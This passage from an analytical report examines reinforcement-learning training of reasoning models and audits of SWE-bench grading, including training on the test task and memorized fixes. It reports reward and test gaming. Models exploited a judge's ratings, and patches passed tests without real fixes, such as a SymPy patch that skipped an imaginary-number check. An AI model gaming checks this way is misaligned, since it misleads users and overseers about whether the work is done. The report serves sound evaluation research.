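3. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model earns a further reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places.
4. The program compares each reward r with the other rewards for the same question, using the formula (r − mean) / standard deviation.
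5. It adjusts the model so that every piece of text in the above-average answers becomes slightly more likely, and every piece in the below-average answers slightly less. Two safeguards keep the change in any one round small.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers to a question are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its weight is +3.87, so training reinforces it much more strongly. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question (leaving aside the reward for format).

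The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of 16 answers contains at least one success about 15% of the time. With a 0.01% chance, that falls to about 0.16%. DeepSeek explains its results in a similar way, saying that the base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for the later training to select and reinforce.

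R1-Zero was not shown how to reason, and its rewards depended only on the final answer and the layout. During 10,400 rounds of training, its single-answer score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, and the model increasingly went back over its own steps. Longer reasoning was thus partly a result of the training, because answers with more checking and backtracking earned more rewards.

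This was cheap by the standards of the field. DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000 for R1-Zero and $294,000 for the whole project, excluding the base model and assuming chips rent for $2 an hour each. A lab that already had a strong base model could therefore raise its scores a lot without training a new base model.

### Training on software tasks

DeepSeek had much less success with software than with math. R1 beat DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, by 41 points on the AIME but by only 7 on SWE-bench Verified (49.2% against 42.0%). DeepSeek attributes the smaller gain to slow checks, which led it to do little reinforcement learning on software tasks. A computer can compare a math answer with the correct one instantly, but checking a bug fix means running the project's tests, and training has to wait for the result. DeepSeek's data did include 8,000 bugs from real GitHub issues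 with tests attached.

In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, trained Meta's model Llama 3.3 with rewards that didn't require running tests. They collected millions of pull requests from GitHub, leaving out every project that SWE-bench uses. They gave the model an issue and the relevant files, and had it write a fix. A program then compared the fix with the one that human programmers had merged. The reward was between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the text matched, or −1 if the fix was in the wrong format.

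This check is crude because it penalizes a correct fix that looks different from the human one and rewards a wrong fix that looks similar. The trained model still reached 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Gym, an earlier open project that did provide software tasks with runnable tests, had reached 32.0% with a smaller model. For this result, SWE-Gym trained the model to imitate successful work by GPT-4o or Claude rather than using reinforcement learning.

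Wei and colleagues ran a simpler comparison that gives a better idea of what the model learned from training. They gave each model the right files and let it write only one patch.

| Version of Llama 3.3 | Patches in the correct format | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Original, vote over 20 answers | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| After training on worked examples | 96.2% | 29.6% |
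| After reinforcement learning | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Most of the sixfold rise from 5.4% to 34.8% could come from learning to format patches correctly rather than from getting better at fixing bugs. The original model failed nearly nine times out of ten because it did not write its patch in the required format. Of the patches it did format correctly, 44% solved the task, compared with 36% after reinforcement learning. The original model may have managed the format mainly on easy tasks, which would raise its success rate. The last two rows are a fairer test of bug-fixing, since both models reliably used the required format. There, the model trained with reinforcement learning leads by about 5 points, which is roughly the margin of error for two separate samples of 500 tasks.

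### Why gradable tasks gain the most

DeepSeek's program marked about 5.3 million answers during R1-Zero's training. Marking on that scale has to be automatic, so the training tasks must have answers that a program can check. Benchmark designers choose such tasks too, because they want to mark thousands of answers cheaply and without dispute.

DeepSeek's list of training questions shows how closely training can match the benchmarks. It contains 26,000 mathematics problems whose answer is a number or formula, as in AIME. It also has 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options each, much like those in GPQA, and 8,000 GitHub bugs with tests, like the tasks in SWE-bench. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily check them.

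For tasks without a definite answer, a laboratory can train another model to act as judge, but the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. This happened when DeepSeek rewarded answers that a judge rated as helpful. The ratings kept rising while the model got worse at contest programming. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 rounds of R1's final training stage, and scored reasoning tasks with fixed rules.

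The results varied by task, as one would expect. R1-Zero, trained only on checkable problems, matched o1 on the AIME but wrote badly and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's replies to everyday requests with those of another model, R1-Zero won 24.7% of the time, while the finished R1, which was also trained on writing and general conversation, won 87.6%. OpenAI found a similar but milder pattern when it asked people to choose between replies from o1-preview and GPT-4o. They strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

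An automatic check misses the same errors in training as in a benchmark, so it also rewards faulty arguments that end in the right number and patches that handle only the tested input. A model that learns to produce such answers in training will still benefit from them on a benchmark that uses the same kind of check.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers. A model can use more of it by producing a longer chain of reasoning. OpenAI found that o1's single-answer score on the AIME rose smoothly as its thinking time multiplied, and ran o1 at the highest test-time compute setting for its published results. For the released o3, OpenAI increased both training compute and the amount of reasoning by another factor of ten.

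The other way is to make several attempts, as some SWE-bench scaffolds did. In general, if each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 41% with five attempts and 99.9% with 64. As with those scaffolds, the extra attempts help only if the system can recognize a good one.

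OpenAI gave its models programming problems from its own job interviews and counted a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts passed the tests. That was reasonable because the tests were part of the question, so a candidate could also run them and submit only code that passed. For SWE-bench, OpenAI instead reported the average success rate of a single attempt, because the tests are hidden.

Without tests, a system can sample many answers and choose the most common one. If a model gets an AIME problem right 40% of the time, and no wrong answer turns up more than 5% of the time, then in 64 attempts the right answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong one gets about three at most. The vote is almost always correct. If instead half of the attempts make the same mistake and give the same wrong number, that number gets about 32 votes. The right answer then wins only about one time in five, which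 is worse than the 40% success rate of a single attempt.

Voting helped o1 much more on the AIME than on GPQA Diamond. With 64 votes, its AIME score rose from 74.4% to 83.3%, while its GPQA Diamond score rose only from 77.3% to 78.0% and fell slightly on the biology questions. This may be because an AIME answer can be any of 1,000 numbers, whereas GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so wrong answers are more likely to coincide. A model that lacks a fact will also tend to make the same mistake every time.

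A third option is a program that scores the attempts. OpenAI trained a version of o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students that allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many more than 50 programs for each problem and chose which to submit using example tests, its own tests and a trained scorer. It scored 213 points, and OpenAI estimates that choosing submissions at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362, enough for a gold medal, even without its selection method, because the contest's grader in effect selected the best programs.

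It is hard to choose among SWE-bench patches by majority vote, because two correct fixes rarely have the same text. Wei and colleagues had their model write tests as well as patches, and used those tests to rank the patches. The score rose from 33.6% with 20 patches per task to 40.0% with 160, but only to 41.0%, their headline figure, with 500.

More attempts cannot explain o1's mathematics score, however. Taking a vote among 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while o1 scored 74.4% with a single answer. o1's answer was much longer, so the comparison does not control for computation. But it does show that GPT-4o could not get the same benefit by answering repeatedly, at least when the final answer was chosen by vote.

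### Training on the test task

A laboratory can prepare a model for a test without showing it the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and set out to measure its effect. They divided 56 base models, which are models not yet trained as chatbots, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around that time, developers had begun to mention practices such as adding questions and answers to the training text, or choosing the training text by its effect on benchmark scores.

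They used two benchmarks: MMLU, with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, with school-level word problems in mathematics. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C the computation that went into its training, and r the score from guessing. The constant c marks the point at which models begin to do better than chance, and α says how fast they improve from there. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of the newer models at equal computation. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

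Next, they trained all 56 models on the same additional data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ, the newer models' advantage at equal computation, shrank to half a point on both benchmarks. That advantage had apparently come from earlier training of the same kind.

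Contamination could have produced the original gap too, if the newer models had memorized the answers. The researchers therefore ran MMLU again without showing the options, and counted as each model's choice whichever of the four answers it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Memorized answers should still have helped, but the newer models' lead fell from about 7 points to less than one. The researchers also turned two benchmarks on which the newer models had no lead into multiple-choice tests, and a lead of 11 to 12 points appeared. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but did not know more than the older ones.

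Many developers look for contamination by comparing texts. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items to find identical passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning. A search like this can find copied questions, but it does not prevent developers from training a model on thousands of new questions of the same type. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such training as cheating. They liken it to runners training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and recommend giving every model the same preparation before comparing them.

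The mathematics result is harder to interpret. Practice on 600,000 problems may teach the format of the test, but it may also teach mathematics. If the older models caught up by learning mathematics, the newer models' lead on GSM8K was a real difference in ability, which the older models could close with the same practice. The MMLU result is not ambiguous in this way, because hiding the options changed only the format.

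### New ability or a better fit

The experiment that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend requires giving models the same further training. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this with o1 and o3, because OpenAI has not released them for that purpose. The published scores still allow some conclusions.

The gains in contest mathematics look mostly real. Format can't explain much of them, since GPT-4o could already write answers as whole numbers, and memorization is an unlikely explanation for R1 at least. DeepSeek's training text for the base model ended in July 2024, and its mathematics problems for reinforcement learning came from contests before 2023. On a Chinese olympiad held after the July cutoff, DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2% and R1 scored 78.8%. R1 had learned to solve new problems, though only those with short answers. Its score is weak evidence of its ability to write proofs, which DeepSeek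 had left out of the training.

In OpenAI's results on GPQA, the single-answer score rose from GPT-4o to o1 by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology, though the biology figure is rough because that part of the set is small. The uneven gains are evidence against a mere improvement at multiple choice, which should have helped about equally in all three subjects because they share the same format. Longer reasoning should help most in physics, where questions often need several steps of calculation, and less in biology, where a missing fact is harder to work out.

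The new ability carried over unevenly to other work. Between o1-preview and o1, the AIME score rose by 30 points, but the SWE-bench score did not change. In hacking contests, where the models had to break into deliberately vulnerable programs, o1 solved 13% of the university-level tasks, while o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI attributes most of this gap to o1-preview being better at following instructions. If that is right, o1's large gain in mathematics was not enough to make up for its weakness in following instructions.

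Wei and colleagues make the strongest claim for transfer. They trained their model only on bug fixes, and its score on MATH, a set of contest problems, rose from 63.2% to 73.7%. But the original model often gave its answer in a form that the grader did not accept. With a more lenient grader it scored 70.9%, which leaves a gain of 2.8 points. On a test of predicting what a short program will output, the score rose by nearly 14 points, but the version trained on worked examples gained 13, so little of that rise is specific to reinforcement learning. Scores on a test of using software libraries did not change. Some skill probably did transfer, but much less than one would conclude from the headline numbers.

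Later work suggests that the breadth of training matters. *Olmo 3* (2025) compared reinforcement learning on one kind of task with training on a mixture. Training only on instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit, raised the model's score on that kind of test but made its answers to ordinary requests worse. With mixed training, the model did about as well on the checkable instructions and kept its general quality. It also received less reward during training while doing as well or better on the final tests, which the paper interprets as a sign that the model was exploiting the checks less.

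Two studies found that gains from training can carry over to a new setting, though neither settles whether this holds for reinforcement learning. *DSGym* (2026) trained a small model on worked examples of general data analysis, and the model also improved on a separate set of scientific tasks. *Skill2Env* (2026) trained a model on artificial tasks, and it improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, in all four scaffolds the researchers tried. The improvement was therefore not specific to one scaffold, but the test was still graded automatically.

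The jump from o1 to o3 on SWE-bench is the hardest to interpret. By the April release, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach o3 when and how to use tools, an ability o1 lacked. A model that can search a repository and run its own code will fix more bugs outside SWE-bench too, so some of the gain should carry over to real work. OpenAI says outside experts found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks. This is some evidence of progress from a source other than automatic grading, although the change is much smaller than on SWE-bench. But OpenAI has not said how many of o3's training tasks were GitHub issues with tests attached, so there is no good way to tell how much of the gain came from better programming and how much from more practice at this kind of test.

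## Audits of SWE-bench's tests: correct fixes rejected and wrong fixes accepted

A SWE-bench score counts patches that pass the hidden tests, so a wrong fix that passes raises the score and a correct fix that fails lowers it.

Suppose a system writes a correct patch for a share c of the tasks. If the tests reject a share r of correct patches and accept a share w of wrong ones, the system's score is

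c(1 − r) + (1 − c)w

If, as an illustration, the tests reject 10% of correct fixes (r) and accept 5% of wrong ones (w), a system that really fixes 5% of the bugs scores 9.25%, and one that fixes 90% scores 81.5%. Accepted wrong fixes distort the scores of weak systems most, because nearly all their patches are wrong, while rejected correct fixes mainly lower the scores of strong systems. If the error rates are the same for both systems, the measured gap between them is 1 − r − w times the real gap, or 85% of it here, so bad grading makes the difference look smaller than it is. Bad grading can exaggerate the difference only if it favours one of the systems.

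### Wrong fixes that pass

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, checked the successes of GPT-4 in SWE-agent by hand. Its score of 12.47% on the full set meant 286 solved tasks. Logs confirmed that 251 of the patches had passed every test, and three of the researchers separately compared each of these with the human fix.

| Finding | Patches | Share of the 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution already in the issue or its comments | 82 | 32.67% |
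| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.74% |
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.75% |
| Change to unrelated files or functions | 9 | 3.59% |
| Correct, but different from the human fix | 76 | 30.27% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the human fix | 15 | 5.98% |

Aleithan and colleagues give the corrected score as 3.97% in one place and 5.49% in another. The difference seems to come from whether the 35 patches without a confirming log are counted. The 91 patches they judged correct are 3.97% of the 2,294 tasks, and adding the 35 makes 126, or 5.49%.

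Both figures exaggerate the grading error because they also exclude the 82 patches whose solution already appeared in the issue or the comments below it. In one SymPy issue, the user had included the exact code needed. A system that copies it shows little skill, but it has fixed the bug, so it should pass the tests. Systems don't see the comments in the standard set-up. Excluding only the 78 incomplete, incorrect or misplaced changes lowers the score from 12.47% to 9.1%.

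They found the same problems on SWE-bench Verified. Of the 112 patches that passed there, 37 had a leaked solution and 25 were incorrect or incomplete. Excluding all 62 cuts the score from 22.4% to 10.0%, and excluding only the incorrect or incomplete ones cuts it to 17.4%. OpenAI's 2024 screening had done little to prevent this because it asked developers whether the tests would reject good fixes but not whether they would accept bad ones.

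Comparing patches by eye is itself unreliable. Aleithan and colleagues count as "incorrect" a GPT-4 patch that, as they describe it, should do the same thing as the human fix. Both patches add a way to go backwards through the items in a Django class that stores them in order. The human fix reverses a dictionary and GPT-4's reverses the dictionary's keys, which they conclude gives a different result, but Python goes through a dictionary by its keys.

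They also collected issues more recent than the tested models' training data and removed those with leaked solutions. GPT-4 in SWE-agent solved 0.55% of these. That drop can't be attributed to grading, because the new tasks may be harder and the model could not have memorized their fixes.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, relied more on running code. They examined 877 passing patches from three systems on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's grader runs only the test files that the human programmers changed along with their fix, so a patch can break something covered by another file and still pass. When the researchers ran every test file in each project, they found that 68 patches, or 7.8%, had broken something. The three systems' scores fell by 3.8 to 5.2 points.

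Next, they had GPT-4o mini write tests that would pass with the human fix and fail with the system's patch, or the reverse. These tests exposed a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the patches. A patch can behave differently from the human fix and still be correct, so they examined a sample of 77 such patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Extrapolating from the sample, they estimate that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which inflated the scores by a little over 6 points. This is a low estimate because it treats every undecided patch as correct.

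One of the wrong patches silenced an error without fixing its cause. A SymPy user reported that creating a point in the plane with automatic simplification switched off failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although the coordinates were 1 and 2. SymPy's check for imaginary numbers was faulty, and the human programmers corrected it. The CodeStory system instead made SymPy skip the check whenever simplification was off. The user's example then worked and the hidden tests passed, but SymPy would also accept a point with imaginary coordinates.

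*UTBoost* took a similar approach. GPT-4o wrote extra tests, and two researchers reviewed each case where a system's patch and the human fix behaved differently. One task required a curve-fitting function to handle missing data. The original test left out values from both columns at once. An IBM system's patch passed that test but crashed when only one column had missing values. The new tests exposed 92 wrong patches across 26 tasks in Verified.

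*UTBoost* also reports a bug in the grader. When the log entry for a test ran over two lines, the grader could mistake a stray line of text for the test's name. After this was fixed and the lists of required tests were corrected for 271 of the 500 tasks, another 79 patches failed. Altogether, the paper identifies 169 wrong patches on Verified and 176 on Lite. On Verified, 11 of 45 entries changed rank. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0% against 54.2% for a system called devlo, but it lost seven tasks and devlo lost three, leaving both at 53.6%.

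The number of wrong patches a study finds depends heavily on its method. *UTBoost* and Wang and colleagues both examined the same OpenHands entry, which had been credited with solving 265 tasks. The corrections in *UTBoost* removed 6 of those, while Wang and colleagues disqualified 19 just by running tests that the projects already had.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched more aggressively. They first had a model write tests for lines of code that the fix affected but the existing tests never ran. Then they had a model write deliberately faulty patches that passed both the old and new tests, and write further tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the tasks on Verified. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the top 30 entries. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the leader dropped from 78.8%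 to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In a presentation of *SWE-ABS*, the researchers sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. The logic was wrong in 46, and 29 were incomplete fixes.

Some of these rejections are debatable, though. In one Django task, the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, asks for a change in how the software passes a password to the PostgreSQL database. The human fix also converts the password to text. The new test uses a password that isn't text, such as a number, and 25 patches fail it without the conversion. The omission may be a real oversight, but a programmer could fairly argue that the issue never mentioned numeric passwords. Yu and colleagues include a step to loosen tests that are tied too closely to the human fix, but using that fix as the standard still risks rejecting correct patches in order to catch wrong ones. The 19.8% therefore probably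 includes some correct patches.

### Correct fixes that fail

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the opposite error, which OpenAI found by examining tasks that its own model kept failing. OpenAI ran o3 64 times on Verified and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported.

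They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests required particular details of the human fix. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests checked for things not requested in the issue. The remaining 7 had other flaws.

The task `pylint-4551` has a test that is too narrow. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code, and it comes with a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of a project's classes. Python lets programmers note what type of value a variable should hold. A user complained that pyreverse ignored these notes, and wanted to see `a : String` in the diagram for a variable marked as text. The programmers who fixed this wrote a helper function and called it `get_annotation`. Their test file begins by importing that function:

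`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

The name `get_annotation` doesn't appear in the issue. If a system puts the same code in a function with another name, or adds it to an existing function, the import fails and the whole test file fails before it has tested any diagrams. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to exclude tasks of this kind when they built SWE-bench, and three developers had reviewed this one for Verified, but neither check removed it.

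The hidden tests for `sympy-18199` check more than the task description asks for. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user pointed out that it misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. In the user's example, a is 289, n is 5 and p is 17, so zero should be in the answer because 0⁵ and 289 are both divisible by 17. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues and extended the function to values of p that are not prime, such as 15. The task description contains only the complaint about zero, but the hidden tests cover all three issues. According to OpenAI, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the rest.

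### A ceiling near 84%

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. These were tasks that a strong model often failed, so tests that reject good answers were probably more common among them than in Verified as a whole. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500 in Verified, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the benchmark was faulty.

If no system can pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest score possible without it is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. This assumes that a correct fix never happens to match what the tests require, which is a little too strict because OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible". It also assumes that a system without inside knowledge could pass all the other tasks. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and o3 may have solved some of them only because it had seen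 the fixes in training.

The figure looked about right when OpenAI published the audit in February 2026, because the best score was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. But that September, Claude Opus 5 scored 97% on the Vals AI leaderboard, failing only 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were flawed, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks.

So 83.6% was not a ceiling in practice. One explanation is that models had memorized solutions, which OpenAI had already suspected when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Another is that newer models are good at guessing what a project's programmers would have done, down to the name of a function or the wording of an error message. A total score doesn't show whether a model remembered the solutions or guessed well.

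### Details the issue leaves open

OpenAI's audit took at least six engineers per task, which makes it expensive to repeat. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried to find overly strict tests automatically. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue and the tests for the bug, but not the repository or the human fix. Each model judged on a scale from 1 to 4 whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A 1 meant the tests check only what the issue describes, and a 4 meant they depend on how the human programmers wrote their fix. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task if both models gave it a 3 or a 4.

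They checked the method on tasks whose quality was already known. It flagged 100 of 112 tasks whose tests human reviewers had found too strict, and 4 of 94 tasks that appeared fine based on both the reviews and the results of earlier systems. In all of Verified, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. One of them concerns a Django form that crashed when a user entered an enormous year. A patch only has to stop the crash to resolve the issue as written, but the test requires the function to return exactly the text `0-0-0`. The test therefore rejects a patch that returns whatever the user typed, even though the form already does this with other invalid dates.

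The 23% figure is higher than OpenAI's 16.4% partly because Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task if even one reasonable fix would fail, whereas OpenAI looked for tasks that were nearly impossible to pass. Strong systems do pass many of the flagged tasks. On average, 31% of the top 30 entries solved a flagged task, compared with 88% for an unflagged task. Flagged tasks also tend to be harder, but the gap remained above 50 percentage points when Aggarwal and Hu compared tasks of similar difficulty.

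A low success rate doesn't prove that the failed patches were right, so Aggarwal and Hu retested 2,186 patches for flagged tasks. Each patch had failed the tests for the bug without breaking anything else. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the test requirements that went beyond the issue, and counted a loosened test only if the unrepaired code still failed it and the human fix still passed. Under the loosened tests, 1,331 of the patches (61%) passed.

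A looser test will accept more patches even if the original test was sound. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the loosened tests were accepting wrong fixes. Some of the 61% must also be wrong fixes accepted in this way.

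If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the top 30 entries would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or roughly 7 to 12 points. Twenty-eight of the 30 would change rank, some by as many as ten places. Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper bound.

### Levels, gaps and the rise of 2024

The corrections for the two errors are similar in size but opposite in direction. Stronger tests lowered the scores of the top 30 entries that Yu and colleagues examined by an average of 14.6 points, and looser tests would raise the median entry's score in Aggarwal and Hu's study by up to 9 points. We can't simply subtract one correction from the other, because the researchers corrected the errors separately and both groups probably overcorrected. But a score of 75% on Verified could easily be ten points too high or somewhat too low as a measure of how many bugs a system really fixed. This uncertainty is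 larger than the sampling error of about 4 points.

Small gaps between systems mean even less. The top five entries in *SWE-ABS* lay within 2.4 points of each other, so almost any change in the grading would have reordered them, and chance alone could have too. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that, after accounting for luck, between 13 and 29 models could plausibly be in the lead on Verified, depending on how much certainty is required.

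Rankings are more reliable when the gaps between systems are larger. Wang and colleagues found that the three systems they studied stayed in the same order when they ran all the projects' tests, and even when they threw out every patch that behaved differently from the human fix, right or wrong. That last step did, however, shrink the second system's lead over the third from 7.2 points to 2.2. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) compares how 276 pairs of systems rank on Verified and on the 1,699 tasks from which OpenAI selected it. Only 2 pairs swapped places, no more than one would expect from a random selection of 500 tasks. Most of the tasks OpenAI left out had failed its screening, so including them lowers every system's score but hardly affects which of two systems scores higher.

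The rise from 4.4% to 71.7% is far too large to have come from these errors. If o3's patches were wrong as often as those in *SWE-ABS*, its score would fall to about 57%. The harshest rate comes from Aleithan and colleagues, who rejected 55% of GPT-4's successes on Verified for any reason, including leaked solutions. At that rate, o3 would still score 32%, about seven times Claude 2's uncorrected score. The old grading also did not hide enough of Claude 2's successes to matter, since the tests would have had to wrongly reject dozens of its solutions.

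The rise from 80.9% to 97% in 2026 is much harder to interpret. A system could score 80.9% while failing all 82 flawed tasks, but to reach 97% it had to pass most of them. Much of this rise may therefore have come from matching details missing from the issues.

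## Answers remembered from training or looked up during the test

A system that has already seen the human fix, in its training data or on the machine where the test runs, can match details that the issue leaves out. Either source can supply information that a programmer fixing the bug at the time could not have had. Reading the issue is part of the task, even when a user has pasted the solution into it, as in a third of the GPT-4 successes that Aleithan and colleagues checked.

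### What models know before they see the code

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested whether models can locate a bug without looking at any code. They gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked for the path of the faulty file. The models had no list of the project's files. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the human fix had changed.

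o3 did best, naming a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For comparison, the researchers used 200 other SWE-bench tasks, 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 245 tasks from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, such as NumPy and PyTorch.

| Model | Verified | Other SWE-bench tasks | Newer issues, same projects | Outside projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June version) | 60% | 59% | 44% | 47% |
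| GPT-4o (August version) | 62% | 59% | 48% | 47% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 73% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| o3 | 76% | 69% | 59% | 55% |

These values come from the paper's chart. The text gives a maximum of 53% for the outside projects and a somewhat higher range for the newer issues.

A model can often name the file that needs fixing without having seen the task before. Anyone who knows Django well can trace a complaint about `ModelBackend.authenticate()` to `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`, and Django supplies over a third of SWE-bench. Some issues even contain the path. But when Liang and colleagues left out every issue with a file path or an import statement, o3 still scored 70% on Verified and 47% on the outside projects, so the gap between them did not shrink.

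The gap has several possible causes besides memorized fixes. OpenAI screened vague issues out of Verified, and clear issues make the file easier to name. The outside projects may have less predictable layouts. The newer issues often concern code that changed after the models were trained, so a model that knew only the older layout would do worse on them. Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized particular tasks and the twelve SWE-bench projects. Their comparison is good evidence that the models are familiar with the older code in those projects, but it can't distinguish knowing a project from remembering a particular bug fix.

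Two further experiments tested more directly whether models remembered the fixes. In one, the researchers deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. In Claude 4 Opus's answers for SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences matched the repaired code, against 18.2% for newer issues from the same projects. But most of the code in a repaired function predates the repair, so a model can score well by reproducing old code. Answers from OpenAI's models were generally less than 2 percentage points closer to the repaired code than to the buggy code.

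In the other experiment, a model saw only the code just before each edit in the human fix and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one edit word for word in 31.6% of the tasks. GPT-4o did so in 18%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini each did so in 12%. It is hard to say how many of these matches came from memory, because an edit may be a single line that a good programmer would also guess, and the researchers didn't repeat this experiment on newer issues.

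### Getting models to recite the fixes

In early 2026, OpenAI looked for memorized fixes more aggressively, using one model to question others. For every task in Verified, GPT-5 received the task's ID, the issue, the human fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the same information out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could change its questions, its instructions to the other model, and the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the other model had revealed, and GPT-5 adjusted its approach. When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions.

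All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID `django-11099`, for a task about a check on usernames, and described the issue and the fix in detail, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy and the four lines of code below it that the human fix had removed. GPT-5.2, given a fragment of an issue about `ModelBackend.authenticate()`, reproduced the new condition from the fix, `if username is None or password is None`.

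OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact human fix, but the new lines are in the wrong place. In the human fix, Django first looks for the username under another name, such as an email address, and stops only if it finds nothing. GPT-5.2 put the check before that search, so Django would reject a login that supplied only an email address and a password. GPT-5.2 had said its answer was approximate and from memory. To produce a working patch, it would still have had to read the code.

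Reciting a fix when asked also doesn't show that memory produced a benchmark score. A normal SWE-bench run doesn't include a questioner who has the solution and spends 15 turns drawing it out of the model. A model that remembers a fix may also be able to work it out, and so would have passed the task anyway. Measuring how much memory adds to the score would require knowing how the same model would do without it. OpenAI published a few examples but didn't report how many fixes the models could recite, so its probe can't provide an estimate.

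The stronger evidence in OpenAI's report comes from an ordinary attempt at the task `django-14725`. Its tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue does not name. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that an `edit_only` setting was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and decided to implement it. Django did add the setting in version 4.1, and the release notes mention it. The model may never have seen the fix, but it would have failed the tests without its knowledge of a later version of Django.

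This was one of the 31 supposedly near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. If it needed such knowledge for all 31, that knowledge added 6.2 points to its score. The true effect could be smaller, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some answers correctly, or larger, because memory may also have helped it on the sound tasks.

### Solving the same task five times

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, tried to tell memory from reasoning by having Claude Opus 4.6 solve each of nine tasks in five separate sessions. Three of the tasks were OpenAI's examples. A memorized answer should come out the same every time, whereas a reasoned one should vary a little.

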